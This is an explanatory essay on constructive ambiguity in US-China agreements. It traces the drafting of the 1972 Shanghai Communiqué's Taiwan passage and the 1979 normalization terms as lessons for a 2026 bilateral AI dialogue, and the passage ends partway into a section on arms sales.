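# Constructive ambiguity in US-China agreements on AI risk

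## What is constructive ambiguity, and why does it matter for US-China talks on AI?

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a government dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence, but they gave it different names. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House fact sheet calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

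Constructive ambiguity is wording that negotiators deliberately choose so that each party to an agreement can read it in its own way. They use it to keep one disagreement from blocking the rest of a deal. American and Chinese diplomats relied on it in the 1970s, when they opened relations without settling the status of Taiwan. Since 2024, the two countries' statements on AI have again contained terms that the two sides word or read differently.

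Joel Singer, a lawyer who negotiated for Israel in the Oslo talks of the 1990s, describes constructive ambiguity as the last step in a negotiation, according to a summary of his paper by the legal organization Law for Palestine. Negotiators first resolve differences that come only from the wording of their drafts. They then compromise on substance, using words that mean the same thing to both sides. For the few points that remain, they sometimes adopt text that both sides can accept because it can be read in two ways.

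*Agreeing to Disagree*, by the international lawyer Michael Byers (2004), gives several reasons why a government would sign an ambiguous text. A state that is losing a point can push for ambiguous language to limit the loss. Two evenly matched delegations in a stalemate can both claim victory, and each can then apply its own reading and keep its position intact for the next round. Byers's main case is UN Security Council Resolution 1441 of November 2002, which required Iraq to account for its weapons and warned of "serious consequences". When the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, they claimed that the resolution authorized the war; France and Russia maintained that it did not. Byers argues that the Council's members almost certainly expected this dispute, since they had worked on five pages for eight weeks and ruled out neither reading. He also cites press reports that the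 French ambassador advised Washington before the war to drop its plan for another resolution and simply "agree to disagree". This evidence is circumstantial, but outsiders can seldom find better evidence of what negotiators intended.

Writers differ on what ambiguous wording hides, and from whom. The Center for Israel Education's *Constructive ambiguity in Middle East peacemaking* describes disagreements that the parties "papered over". Byers rejects that description for Resolution 1441 and says the Council members acted "with their eyes open". Both can be right if the negotiators knew they disagreed and the wording hid this from the public. James Sebenius, who studies negotiation at Harvard, defines constructive ambiguity as drafting that lets people go forward in ways they would like but cannot state openly, often because of politics at home, according to the Nixon Foundation's interview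 summary, *James Sebenius is co-author of "Kissinger the Negotiator"*. In that case the parties may hardly disagree at all, and the wording hides how close they are. The danger is then that domestic critics can expose the agreement, rather than that events can expose a disagreement.

People usually credit the phrase to Henry Kissinger, who ran American foreign policy for much of the period from 1969 to 1977. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The Nixon Foundation presents the phrase as Kissinger's own without pointing to a speech or document in which he coined it. The phrase was in use by the autumn of 1978, when Time's *The Uses and Abuses of Ambiguity* applied it to the Camp David accords between Israel and Egypt. Brookings' *When ambiguity is destructive* calls it a technique that Kissinger was the first to employ, in the 1970s. That is wrong, because the practice is older. Members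 of the Security Council wrote a famous example in 1967, before Kissinger entered the White House, and Pehar (2005), in *Diplomatic Ambiguity*, quotes the French diplomat François de Callières complaining about equivocal treaty articles in the eighteenth century. Pehar also quotes Kissinger's earlier book *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, which described ambiguity as a Soviet method for making the West hesitate. Kissinger can fairly claim to have made ambiguity a respectable diplomatic tool. In November 1973 he helped Israel and Egypt reach a six-point ceasefire agreement with a clause about returning to the lines of October 22. Egypt read the clause as requiring an Israeli withdrawal, while Israel read it as requiring only talks.

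### What counts as constructive ambiguity

People loosely use the term "constructive ambiguity" for at least five ways of leaving something open. The examples below from the United Nations and the World Trade Organization (WTO) come from Byers.

- A term with two readings: in Resolution 242, after the Six-Day War of 1967, the Security Council called for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", which Arab governments took to mean all of the territories and Israel took to mean some.
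- A vague term: in the 1974 Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, UN members dealt with payment for seized foreign property in language general enough to hold both camps' positions and change neither.
- Silence: in the 1979 convention against hostage-taking, states neither granted nor denied a right to rescue hostages by force on another state's territory, although Israel's raid at Entebbe in Uganda had prompted the negotiations.
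- A question postponed: in the WTO agreement on intellectual property, members wrote contradictory sentences about protection for plants and promised to review them four years after the agreement took effect.
- Parallel statements: in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States and China each set out its own position on Taiwan without the other's assent.

Byers calls both the UN and WTO cases "intentional ambiguity"; his 2021 update, *Still agreeing to disagree*, adopts the word "constructive". A narrower usage is more helpful, because the five can go wrong in different ways. Pehar defines ambiguity as language with several possible but incompatible meanings, where the reader knows the meanings but cannot tell which one applies. A quarrel over Resolution 242 is therefore about whether it means all the territories or only some. A vague term clearly covers some cases but has uncertain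 limits, so the parties argue about degree. Ambiguous and vague terms are both constructive ambiguity if the drafters chose them on purpose.

Silence and postponement leave the parties no wording to dispute, although a promise to return to a question commits them to reopening it. Parallel statements put the disagreement in the text, where any reader can see it. The UN General Assembly did this with whole documents in 1975, when it adopted two resolutions on Korea on the same day under a single number. It declared the armistice indispensable to peace in resolution A, and declared in resolution B that peace could not last while the armistice stayed as it was.

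Strategic ambiguity, unlike constructive ambiguity, is one state's policy of not saying what it would do, and it needs no partner or shared text. The standard example is the American refusal to say whether US forces would defend Taiwan against an attack. According to an article in the security policy magazine War on the Rocks, Washington wants to deter Beijing from using force while assuring it that Taiwan does not have US approval for independence, and to reassure Taipei without making it too confident of American help. In May 2026 Xi asked Donald Trump directly whether he would defend the island, and Trump says he replied that he does not talk about that. YaleGlobal's *Leveraging ambiguity in foreign relations* argues that ambiguity adds to risk in world affairs but can do good when states practise it by agreement.

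The line between constructive ambiguity and deception is harder to draw. Callières blamed treaty disputes on the "ignorance" of one party, which thinks it has made peace, and the "dexterity" of the other, which has kept a phrase in reserve as a pretext for war. The American political scientist Fred Iklé, whom Pehar also quotes, describes a government that knows what its partner expected and later pretends to have understood something else. Iklé's example is the Yalta Declaration of 1945, which Stalin read in a way that justified the Soviet takeover of Poland. But Pehar notes that, according to the American diplomat Averell Harriman, President Roosevelt knew about the ambiguities at Yalta and did not mind them as long as he could offer his own reading. Whether an ambiguity is deceptive therefore depends on what each party knew when it accepted the text. If both knew of the rival reading, neither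 deceived the other, even if they become angry later. This test is hard to apply because a government with a grievance has a strong reason to deny that it knew.

### The documents, and how far they bind

The effect of ambiguous wording depends largely on the kind of text it appears in. Five kinds of diplomatic text matter for the US-China record.

| Document | Who agrees to the words | How far it binds |
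|---|---|---|
| Treaty | All parties, who accept one text formally, often by ratification | International law obliges the parties to keep it |
| Joint communiqué | Both governments, usually at the end of a summit or high-level visit | Seldom a treaty; breaking it costs trust and reputation |
| Joint statement | Both governments, often on a single subject | As with a communiqué |
| Unilateral statement | One party, which declares how it reads an agreement | Does not bind the other party; may commit the speaker |
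| Readout | One government, which publishes its own account of a meeting | Binds nobody; serves as evidence of what that government says happened |

Whether a joint communiqué is legally binding depends on its terms and the circumstances in which the governments drew it up, rather than on its label. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1978, in a case between Greece and Turkey, that a communiqué can be a binding agreement. In practice, governments choose communiqués because they can finish them in days without needing a legislature's approval.

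Ambiguous wording often comes with unilateral statements. Time reported that letters accompanying the text signed at Camp David in 1978 spelled out some of the rival interpretations. According to the Middle East Institute, negotiators used to write proposals vague enough for both sides to accept, but in Trump's Middle East diplomacy the parties instead give vague "yes, but" answers, which the American administration treats as a yes. With the older method, the two sides at least have a shared text.

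Readouts give readers even less to rely on. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) carried a Foreign Ministry spokesman's account of what the two leaders had agreed about AI. Each government also published its own list of the September results, which is how one dialogue could end up with two names.

An authentic text is a language version of an agreement that the parties treat as authoritative. When an agreement has two authentic texts, differences between them can create ambiguity. The French version of Resolution 242 calls for Israel to leave "des territoires occupés", the occupied territories, while the English version omits the article. Byers quotes the French jurist Guy de Lacharrière, who recalled that some delegates would accept only the French version and others only the English, so the Council could not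 have adopted the resolution without the mismatch. Drafters working in English and Chinese could use the same device.

Verification is how one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement, through methods such as inspections, satellite photographs and exchanges of data. It requires a promise exact enough to check. In Resolution 1441, the UN Security Council gave inspectors wider powers in Iraq but left open what would follow if they reported that Iraq had failed to comply. The inspectors could do their work, but governments disagreed over whether the resolution already allowed war.

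### Taiwan in 1971, AI in 2026

In 1971 two governments each claimed to be the lawful government of all China, including Taiwan. The Communists had won the civil war in 1949 and ruled the mainland from Beijing as the People's Republic of China. The defeated Nationalists had withdrawn to Taiwan and ruled it from Taipei as the Republic of China. The United States recognized Taipei and had no diplomatic relations with Beijing. It had signed a treaty in 1954 to help defend Taiwan and kept troops there. When Kissinger came to Beijing in secret that July, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told him that American forces would have to leave Taiwan and the Taiwan Strait. New Lines Magazine's *The diplomatic subterfuge that led to the dangerous standoff over Taiwan today* recounts that Zhou also wanted Washington to recognize the People's Republic as China's sole legitimate government and Taiwan as an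 inalienable part of its territory. President Nixon could not publicly grant all this without abandoning an ally, but the demands included Beijing's central claim, which Zhou could not give up.

The dispute over AI does not involve territory, and the two governments share some of the dangers. They have four main risks to discuss. The first is misuse by people outside any government. Tsinghua CISS, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that small groups or even individuals could gain biological capabilities that only state laboratories once had. The second is cyberattack, where the centre worries that a government could mistake an AI-enabled incident for deliberate escalation. The third is military use, because AI in weapons and command systems can leave officers less time to think. The fourth is loss of human control, in which an AI system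 acts in ways that its operators did not intend and cannot readily stop. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the centre's deputy director, Xiao (2026), pointed to a growing number of incidents with the most advanced systems and called it remarkable that the two countries had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024.

The two sides held those 2024 talks even though they seem to have wanted different things from them. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated them largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington treated them as a specialized channel for managing security risks. The communication channel for AI incidents, which the governments also announced in September 2026, needs more precise wording than talks do, because an official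 deciding whether to send a warning gets little help from a term that the two capitals read differently. Berkowitz noted that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Constructive ambiguity has had mixed results. The Japan Times' *Beijing flubs art of ambiguity in Nobel affair* (2010) suggests that without ambiguity over Taiwan, the United States and China might never have agreed on diplomatic relations in 1979. Brookings holds that the same technique prolonged the Oslo process between Israel and the Palestinians for more than twenty years and finally doomed it. Talks on AI therefore raise the questions of when ambiguous wording makes cooperation possible between governments that would otherwise sign nothing, and when it defeats that cooperation because neither side can check the promise or each accuses the other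 of breaking it.

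## How did the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué record a disagreement and still produce an agreement?

On February 27, 1972, during President Nixon's week-long visit to China, the two governments issued a joint communiqué in Shanghai. On Vietnam, Korea, Japan and South Asia, each government stated its own view in its own paragraph, making their differences clear. They used constructive ambiguity mainly for Taiwan. The drafting records show that the Chinese asked for the plain statements of disagreement, while the Americans wanted the ambiguity.

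### Seven drafts in October 1971

Kissinger, then national security adviser, went back to Beijing in October 1971 to prepare for Nixon's visit. He reported afterwards that he and Zhou Enlai had gone through seven drafts of a communiqué in eleven hours of meetings. His memorandum is in the State Department's official documentary history, *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XVII* (Office of the Historian, 2006). *Journey into the history books* (Zhao, 2022), a Chinese account, also describes "intense exchanges" that month.

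Kissinger handed over the first draft on the evening of October 22. He called it "highly conventional" and admitted that it glided over differences with vague generalizations. In the full text, published in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-13, Documents on China, 1969-1972*, Nixon and Zhou regret that turmoil persists in many parts of the world and hope that good principles will avert conflict, which is general enough that almost any two governments could have signed it.

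Zhou at first called the draft a basis for discussion, but on the morning of October 24 he came back with explicit instructions from Mao and attacked it for an hour. He said that a communiqué that hid the two countries' fundamental differences would have an "untruthful appearance", and that it was the kind of banality the Soviets would sign without meaning or observing it. Kissinger replied just as harshly that Beijing would not respect the United States if Washington began by betraying its old friends. But he accepted the idea of each side stating its own view, as long as they also set out some common ground.

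The Chinese produced their own draft that night. On Vietnam, Korea and Japan, they wrote out their position at length and left a blank for the American one, but on Taiwan they wrote the American position themselves. In their wording, the United States would encourage the Chinese to settle "this internal question" through peaceful negotiations, would do nothing to separate Taiwan from China, and would remove its troops from the island once it had left Indochina. If Nixon had called Taiwan an internal Chinese question in his own statement, he would have conceded Beijing's central claim.

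On October 25 Kissinger tried to keep short joint positions on the regional disputes alongside the separate ones. Zhou refused. He said that governments should announce common positions only where they had them, and that neither side would benefit from appearing to run Asia together. He also warned that the two governments would explain vague agreements in contradictory ways and end up quarreling in public after the summit. His warning is a fair summary of the case against constructive ambiguity, and Kissinger adopted it in his report to Nixon. He wrote that joint positions on Indochina, Japan or Korea would need language that "each side could interpret as it wished", and that allies would search it for hidden meanings.

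Each side negotiated over the other's parallel statements. Kissinger got the Chinese to drop their demands that American troops leave South Korea and Japan. In February Qiao Guanhua, the vice foreign minister who negotiated the final text, argued at length against the word "just" in the American paragraph on Vietnam. Still, each side could tolerate more in a paragraph that it did not have to endorse. In October Kissinger had told Zhou that no American president could sign a document calling revolution the irresistible trend of history, and the Chinese changed "revolution" to "progress". In February they changed it back. Kissinger said the change would make some people extremely unhappy but that he would not call attention to it, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972) for the night of February 25. The published text, which the USC US-China Institute reproduces,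 includes the line with "revolution".

The agreement is in the passages that begin with "the two sides", which the Nixon Foundation's *Creating the Shanghai Communique* (2013) quotes. In them, both governments declared that better relations were in every country's interest and that they wanted to reduce the danger of war. They opposed attempts by any other country to dominate the Asia-Pacific region, referring chiefly to the Soviet Union without naming it. They also promised to encourage trade and exchanges, and agreed that Washington would send a senior representative to Beijing from time to time.

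Differences between English and Chinese caused trouble even in the promise not to seek hegemony. The English draft said that each side "will" not seek it. Qiao asked for "should", which he thought matched the Chinese and made the duty clearer. Kissinger thought "should" weakened the promise, because "will" commits a government to something and "should" only expresses a moral view. The published English text has "should".

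### The Taiwan passage, phrase by phrase

By the morning of October 26, Kissinger and Zhou had a tentative text for everything except Taiwan. Zhou agreed with Kissinger that the Chinese wanted to be explicit on Taiwan and the Americans wanted to be ambiguous. The next day, Nixon told Kissinger that they ought to be smart enough "to work out some fuzzy language". The American statement changed as follows between the first draft and the published text, which an account by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives in full.

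| Text | What "all Chinese" maintain | American attitude to that view | Settlement | American forces on Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First American draft, October 22, 1971 | There is one China | "Takes note" of it | Washington will support an "equitable and peaceful resolution" | No mention |
| First Chinese draft, October 24 | There is one China | No comment | The Chinese will settle an "internal question" by peaceful negotiations | All leave after the withdrawal from Indochina |
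| Tentative draft, October 26 (Taiwan wording still in dispute) | There is one China, and Taiwan is a province of it | "Does not challenge" it | Washington hopes for peaceful negotiations "consistent with this position" | Gradual reduction, then complete withdrawal |
| Communiqué, February 27, 1972 | There is one China, and Taiwan is a part of it | "Does not challenge" it | Washington has an "interest" in a peaceful settlement by the Chinese themselves | Complete withdrawal is the "ultimate objective"; reductions follow as tension falls |

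With the word "acknowledges", Washington accepts that certain people hold a view. It does not adopt the view. Zhou understood the difference well. On October 21 he had described to Kissinger how Britain proposed to treat Beijing's claim to Taiwan: "Not recognize but acknowledge." Lawyers might see a slight distinction there, he said. (The Chinese text of 1979 uses a different verb for "acknowledge", which started an argument of its own.)

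The phrase "all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait" relies on the one point the rival Chinese governments agreed on, that there was only one China. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader in Taipei, also insisted on this, so he could hardly object to the sentence. The sentence does not identify China's rightful government, an omission that PBS credits to "deft phrasing". The phrase was false as a description of what people believed, and both negotiators had reason to know this because they had spent part of the October 21 meeting discussing demonstrations outside the United Nations for Taiwan's independence.

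The phrase "does not challenge that position" went further than "takes note", and when Kissinger offered it, he told Zhou that he was stretching his instructions. It let Beijing tell its public that the Americans had stopped opposing its claim, while Washington could say that it had merely declined to argue. But the wording would also make it hard for American officials to say publicly that Taiwan's status was undetermined, as the State Department had done until mid-1971.

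In the next sentence, the United States restates its "interest" in a peaceful settlement "by the Chinese themselves". Beijing made no promise here. Kissinger's first draft included a statement by Zhou that China had not chosen to settle the matter by force, which the Chinese left out. Nixon wanted the sentence to refer to the Chinese "on both sides of the Strait". Qiao agreed at first, then reported that Zhou saw no need for the addition. But Qiao said Beijing would not object if Washington explained the phrase that way. Kissinger replied that he would present it as "our mutual understanding", so the understanding was more specific than the wording.

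The sentences on troops have two readings. Washington affirmed the "ultimate objective" of withdrawing all its forces from Taiwan "with this prospect in mind", meaning the prospect of a peaceful settlement. China could announce that the Americans had promised to leave, and the Americans could answer that complete withdrawal depended on that settlement and had no date. Kissinger had resisted the phrase "final withdrawal" because it would make the administration seem to have conceded too much, according to a summary in the Office of the Historian's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*. In the meantime, Washington would reduce its forces as tension "in the area" fell. The drafters did not specify whether the area was the Taiwan Strait or Indochina, and the Indochina reading gave Beijing a reason to help end the Vietnam War.

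In the communiqué, the United States did not recognize the People's Republic, endorse its claim to Taiwan, set a date for withdrawing its troops or end its defence treaty with Taipei. Beijing did not renounce force. It put off the demands Zhou had made in 1971 but did not drop them, and in its own statement it repeated that it was the sole legal government of China and that American troops must leave Taiwan.

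### The missing treaty

Nixon and Kissinger had kept Secretary of State William Rogers out of the drafting. In Beijing, Rogers met separately with the Chinese foreign minister on subjects such as trade and exchanges. By the time Kissinger gave him the text on February 26, Nixon and Zhou had accepted the Taiwan paragraph. That night, in Hangzhou, Kissinger took Rogers's objections to Qiao. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972) for that meeting records Kissinger saying that he did not need Rogers's approval but feared that a "mutinous bureaucracy" would take its complaints to the public. He wanted Rogers to feel that he had "done something" to the communiqué.

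Rogers asked for three changes to the Taiwan paragraph. He wanted "the Chinese" instead of "all Chinese", because "all" sounded a little ridiculous in English. He preferred "does not challenge this" to "does not challenge that position". Like Nixon, he also wanted the settlement to come from the Chinese on both sides of the Strait. Qiao refused all three. He said that Nixon had personally made a proposal the day before, that Zhou had accepted it, and that there would be no communiqué if the Americans insisted on reopening it.

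The more serious objection was about defence commitments. In the draft, the United States promised to honour its commitments to South Korea and Japan but did not mention its treaty with Taipei, so a reader could conclude that the United States no longer meant to defend Taiwan. According to the Hangzhou record, Kissinger told Qiao that the draft named only two countries and that the Philippines and Thailand would also ask where they stood. This does not support PBS's account that the draft named every Asian treaty partner except Taiwan.

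Kissinger first suggested a general sentence saying that the United States would maintain its existing commitments. Qiao pointed out that this would obviously include the commitment to Chiang Kai-shek, and Kissinger did not press him. He offered instead to remove the word "commitment" from the passages on Korea and Japan. The United States would promise Korea "close ties and support" and speak of its friendship with Japan. Qiao was reluctant to change anything so late, but the published communiqué follows this approach and mentions no American defence treaty, so the absence of Taiwan's did not stand out.

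The communiqué did not mention the US treaty with Taipei, so the Americans reaffirmed it in unilateral statements. Kissinger did so at his press conference in Shanghai, and Nixon did so when he landed at Andrews Air Force Base. The following week, Kissinger told Taipei's ambassador that Beijing knew the commitment was in force, according to a record from the Office of the Historian. Rogers gave the ambassador the same assurance on March 2, according to Taiwan Today. Beijing did not have to accept these statements because none of them appeared in a document it had helped issue.

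### What Nixon told Zhou in private

Nixon had been much plainer on February 22, in his first long meeting with Zhou. He listed five principles, beginning with "There is one China, and Taiwan is a part of China." He added that the United States would make no more statements that Taiwan's status was undetermined, "if I can control our bureaucracy" (Wilson Center, *Nixon Goes to China*). He also said that the United States would not support an independence movement on Taiwan and would accept any peaceful solution the two sides of the Strait worked out (summary accompanying the USC US-China Institute's *Memorandum of Conversation*, 1972). He said he would reduce American forces on the island as the situation in Southeast Asia allowed.

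The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What is the Secret Agreement between the United States and China* compares these words with the communiqué and finds ambiguity only in the public text. This is true of the claim that Taiwan is part of China, which Nixon made in his own name in private and attributed to "all Chinese" in public. But "secret agreement" is too strong, because Nixon was describing the policy he intended to follow. Zhou saw this weakness and had told Kissinger in October that Beijing could be in real trouble if another administration had to carry out their understandings. Nixon's first principle also left out who governed China, at a time when Washington still recognized the Nationalists.

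Zhou and Kissinger both knew that some of their disagreement was real. In October Zhou had said that Washington must declare its defence treaty with Taiwan void once US troops had left the island, and that the two countries could establish diplomatic relations only after that. Kissinger had said that the treaty would lapse if Taiwan and the mainland reunited peacefully, and he hoped that events would make a formal step unnecessary. He was less hopeful with Nixon, predicting on October 14 that Beijing might grow impatient after the American election and that relations might then break down over its demands.

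Even so, there was much less ambiguity between the two governments than the text suggests. Kissinger told Zhou in October that on Taiwan it was possible "to do more than we can say". The National Security Council staff drew up a numbered list of the commitments he made on that trip. In March 1972 his aide Winston Lord expanded it into a checklist of understandings with Beijing that gave the date, participants and status of each. This record-keeping suggests that the Americans were not counting on a misunderstanding. The wording shielded leaders from critics at home, as in Sebenius's account of constructive ambiguity. Kissinger had told Zhou that 62 percent of Americans opposed Taiwan's expulsion from the United Nations.

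The people who knew least about the talks were mostly American officials and Taiwan's government. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation between Richard Nixon and Zhou Enlai* (1972) lists Kissinger and two of his staff as the only other Americans at the February 22 meeting. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, Kissinger had refused to use State Department interpreters because he feared leaks. A member of the American party recalls in ChinaFile's *With Nixon in China* that Nixon left Secretary of State Rogers and everyone else from the State Department out of his meeting with Mao. On March 7 Kissinger joked to White House staff that he would bring them up to the level of an ordinary reader of Time (White House, 1972).

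This secrecy made the private assurances harder to keep. Kissinger admitted to Zhou in October that American officials were still following the old policy, partly because nobody had told them the details of the July talks. Nixon wondered aloud whether he could control his bureaucracy while promising that officials would obey a rule most of them did not know about.

### Why it worked in 1972

Both governments wanted a better relationship for reasons that had little to do with Taiwan, chiefly their concern about the Soviet Union. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969. Nixon was preparing for a summit in Moscow in May 1972, where he would sign the SALT I arms control agreement. Kissinger told him that with a good reception in China and "a decent communiqué" he would be "in business with the Russians". On February 23, Kissinger and Qiao discussed both the communiqué and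 confidential American information about Soviet weapons in the same meeting. Neither government wanted to lose this cooperation in a quarrel over Taiwan.

They could also wait to resolve the Taiwan issue. Zhou repeatedly told Kissinger that he needed a clear direction but no deadlines. According to Kissinger, Zhou even preferred that some American forces stay on Taiwan for the time being to keep Japanese forces out. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs, as quoted by the Nixon Foundation, that the basic theme of the trip was "to put off the issue of Taiwan for the future". The Taiwan passage required a reduction in American troops but little else soon, and Washington already planned to withdraw many of those troops when the Vietnam War ended.

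In the meantime, each government could check whether the other was keeping to the arrangement. The Chinese could follow American troop numbers and American officials' statements about Taiwan's status, and Zhou did so closely. In October he complained about the State Department's phrase "one China and two governments" and about George Bush, the American ambassador to the United Nations, for repeating it. The two sides could also raise suspected breaches privately, which makes an ambiguous text easier to sustain. Kissinger told Zhou that if Beijing named any American who was encouraging Taiwan's independence, Nixon would remove that person. Summaries by the Office of the Historian show that in March 1972 the two governments agreed to make Paris their public point of contact, and that they used China's ambassador to the United Nations in New York for secret messages.

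One case cannot show how much each of these conditions mattered. The two sides probably wanted an agreement because of the Soviet threat, and they could reach one without settling the Taiwan question because there were no deadlines.

### The people who had no say

Nobody represented Taiwan in the talks. Two outside governments described what "all Chinese" on the island believed, and Nixon privately ruled out American support for independence, which some people there wanted. When Zhou remarked that the independence movement worried Chiang Kai-shek too, Kissinger replied that Beijing and Taipei agreed about it. But the Nationalists ruled Taiwan under martial law, so their opinion was poor evidence of what its inhabitants wanted. Rogers came closest to raising this problem when he objected to the phrase "all Chinese", but Kissinger relayed his objection as one about English style.

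Defenders of the communiqué reply that the United States only postponed the question of Taiwan's status. The defence treaty stayed in force, and Washington recorded its interest in a peaceful settlement. Demanding the islanders' consent would almost certainly have ended the talks, since Qiao threatened to abandon the communiqué over Rogers's three small edits. The Nixon Foundation also quotes President Obama, who said in 2009 that Nixon's meeting with Mao had looked inexcusable but had helped set China on a path that lifted millions of its citizens out of poverty. That argument defends the opening to China as a whole, but not the communiqué's treatment of the people of Taiwan.

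The better defense of the communiqué is that it postponed the Taiwan question, which left the island outside Beijing's control and kept other outcomes possible. That rebuts the charge that Nixon gave Taiwan away, but not the complaint about consent, because a settlement "by the Chinese themselves" could have been a bargain between Mao and Chiang, neither of whom the people of Taiwan had elected.

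## What did the 1979 normalization settle, and what did it leave open?

In the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué, the United States and China declared that progress toward normal relations was in every country's interest, but they did not establish diplomatic relations until almost seven years later. The communiqué's wording let them avoid agreeing on which government was China's rightful one, but the United States had to choose one government to send its ambassador to.

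Beijing also had three conditions. The United States had to end diplomatic relations with Taipei, withdraw its forces and military installations from Taiwan and the Taiwan Strait, and end the 1954 defence treaty. Washington could not meet these conditions through careful drafting, because each required it to act.

### The delay until 1978

Nixon and Kissinger tried to finish normalizing relations in Nixon's second term. The two countries opened liaison offices in each other's capitals in 1973, but Nixon resigned in August 1974 without an agreement. When Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977, the prospects looked poor, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's volume of documents on China for 1977 to 1980. Conservative Republicans such as Ronald Reagan rejected any deal at Taiwan's expense, and Carter thought his predecessors had abased themselves before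 the Chinese.

Carter's advisers also disagreed. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance did not want to damage relations with Moscow, and Richard Holbrooke, who ran Asian policy under Vance, hoped to open relations with Vietnam, which was becoming China's enemy. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and his China specialist, Michel Oksenberg, wanted a deal with Beijing. Brzezinski expected that a partnership with China would make the Soviets less secure and improve their behaviour.

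Washington had still not decided to accept the three conditions when Vance visited Beijing in August 1977, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Establishment of Sino-U.S. Diplomatic Relations and Vice Premier Deng Xiaoping's visit*. Carter had decided to accept them by the time Brzezinski went there in May 1978. He thought normalization would be too difficult before the congressional elections of November 1978 and wanted it finished before late 1979, when the next presidential campaign would be close. Nobody had found better wording on Taiwan in the meantime, but the ambiguity of 1972 had kept the relationship going until a president was willing to accept Beijing's conditions.

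### The terms with dates

The talks began in Beijing on July 5, 1978. Leonard Woodcock, the head of the American liaison office there, reported to Washington through a secret channel that only a few senior officials could see. On September 19 Carter told Chai Zemin, Woodcock's counterpart in Washington, that the United States was willing to honour the three conditions, according to the White House record of their meeting.

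Deputy Foreign Minister Han Nianlong delivered Beijing's considered reply in seven points on December 4. Woodcock sent them to Washington almost word for word in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Liaison Office in China (Woodcock)*. Han agreed to issue a joint communiqué on January 1, 1979. He accepted that the Americans would need some time to wind up their affairs on Taiwan, but he did not accept an open-ended "interim period". The table compares his demands with the terms the two governments announced less than two weeks later.

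| Han's demand on December 4, 1978 | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|
| End diplomatic relations with Taipei | The United States recognizes the People's Republic as China's sole legal government and ends relations with Taipei | January 1, 1979 |
| Withdraw all forces | The remaining American troops leave Taiwan within four months | End of April 1979 |
| Abrogate the defence treaty | Washington gives a year's notice, as the treaty allows | January 1, 1980 |
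| No ambassadors until Washington has met all three conditions | The two countries exchange ambassadors | March 1, 1979 |
| Declare all official agreements with Taipei void | No joint announcement; Washington keeps the other agreements in effect until it can replace them | None |

China gave way on the order of events by letting the embassies open about two months before the deadline for withdrawing the troops and ten months before the treaty expired. In exchange, China got a date for meeting each of its three conditions.

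Han had also wanted the communiqué to record Carter's acceptance of the conditions. Carter wrote on the cable that the wording must not be "difficult or embarrassing to either nation" and that private agreements could supplement it. The joint text covered recognition, the exchange of ambassadors and unofficial ties with Taiwan. The Americans announced the end of the treaty and the withdrawal of troops in a unilateral statement issued at the same time. Vance and Brzezinski sent both texts to the American ambassador in Taipei (*Backchannel Message From Secretary of State Vance*). Beijing lost little, because it could see whether the troops had gone, whichever document contained the promise.

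Carter began to carry out the terms before they took effect. On December 30 he instructed every federal department on how to deal with Taiwan without official relations, in a *Memorandum From the President on United States Relations* (1978). The two governments' accounts differ on the deadline for American forces to leave, though the difference mattered only until they had left. The Chinese ministry writes that they were to leave before April 1, while an American military assessment, the Nautilus Institute's *1978 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), gives April 30, which matches the four months in the American statement.

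### Two statements about the use of force

At the September meeting, Carter told Chai that he would see no other obstacles to normalization if they could resolve two issues: arms sales to Taiwan and a statement Washington intended to make about a peaceful settlement of the Taiwan question. Carter did not expect Beijing to confirm the statement, but he expected Beijing not to contradict it.

Chai replied that China would make no promise about how it would "liberate" Taiwan, and Han explained why in December. He said a pledge not to use force would amount to giving up sovereignty. It would also make the Nationalists so arrogant that they would never negotiate, leaving force as the only way. Beijing also didn't think it owed Washington anything for meeting the three conditions. Han said the United States was the one in debt over Taiwan and quoted a proverb that whoever ties a knot must untie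 it. Carter, who had told his negotiators that any improvement in relations should be reciprocal, put a question mark beside the word "debt".

Han then said that Beijing would not object if American leaders expressed hope for a peaceful solution, but that it would issue its own statement that how to reunify the country was entirely China's internal affair. Carter wrote "ok" beside this offer. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, Brzezinski described the offer to Carter as a promise not to contradict the American statement and predicted that China's statement would not mention recovering Taiwan by force.

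The two governments followed this plan. In its statement, the United States declared a continuing interest in a peaceful resolution and said it "expects" the Chinese to settle the issue peacefully themselves. "Expects" is stronger than the "hope" Han had offered to tolerate, but it still describes an American attitude and attributes no promise to Beijing. China's statement followed Han's formula. The two statements are compatible because Washington can expect peace while Beijing insists that the choice of means is its own.

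The joint document of 1972 included the American sentence on peaceful settlement, but by 1979 each government needed a separate statement on the subject. Neither misled the other about it. Deng Xiaoping, by then China's most powerful leader, visited Washington early in 1979 and told Carter that China was willing to settle the matter peacefully but would not promise to refrain from force. Even so, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs treats the American position as proof that the United States had not entirely stopped interfering in China's affairs. The ministry also describes the American request that China not contradict this position as a hope Brzezinski expressed, "not as a condition", whereas Carter had presented it to Chai as one of two obstacles.

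### Woodcock and Deng on arms sales

Separate statements would not work for arms sales. If Carter announced that the sales would continue, Beijing would have to object in public, both then and at every new sale.

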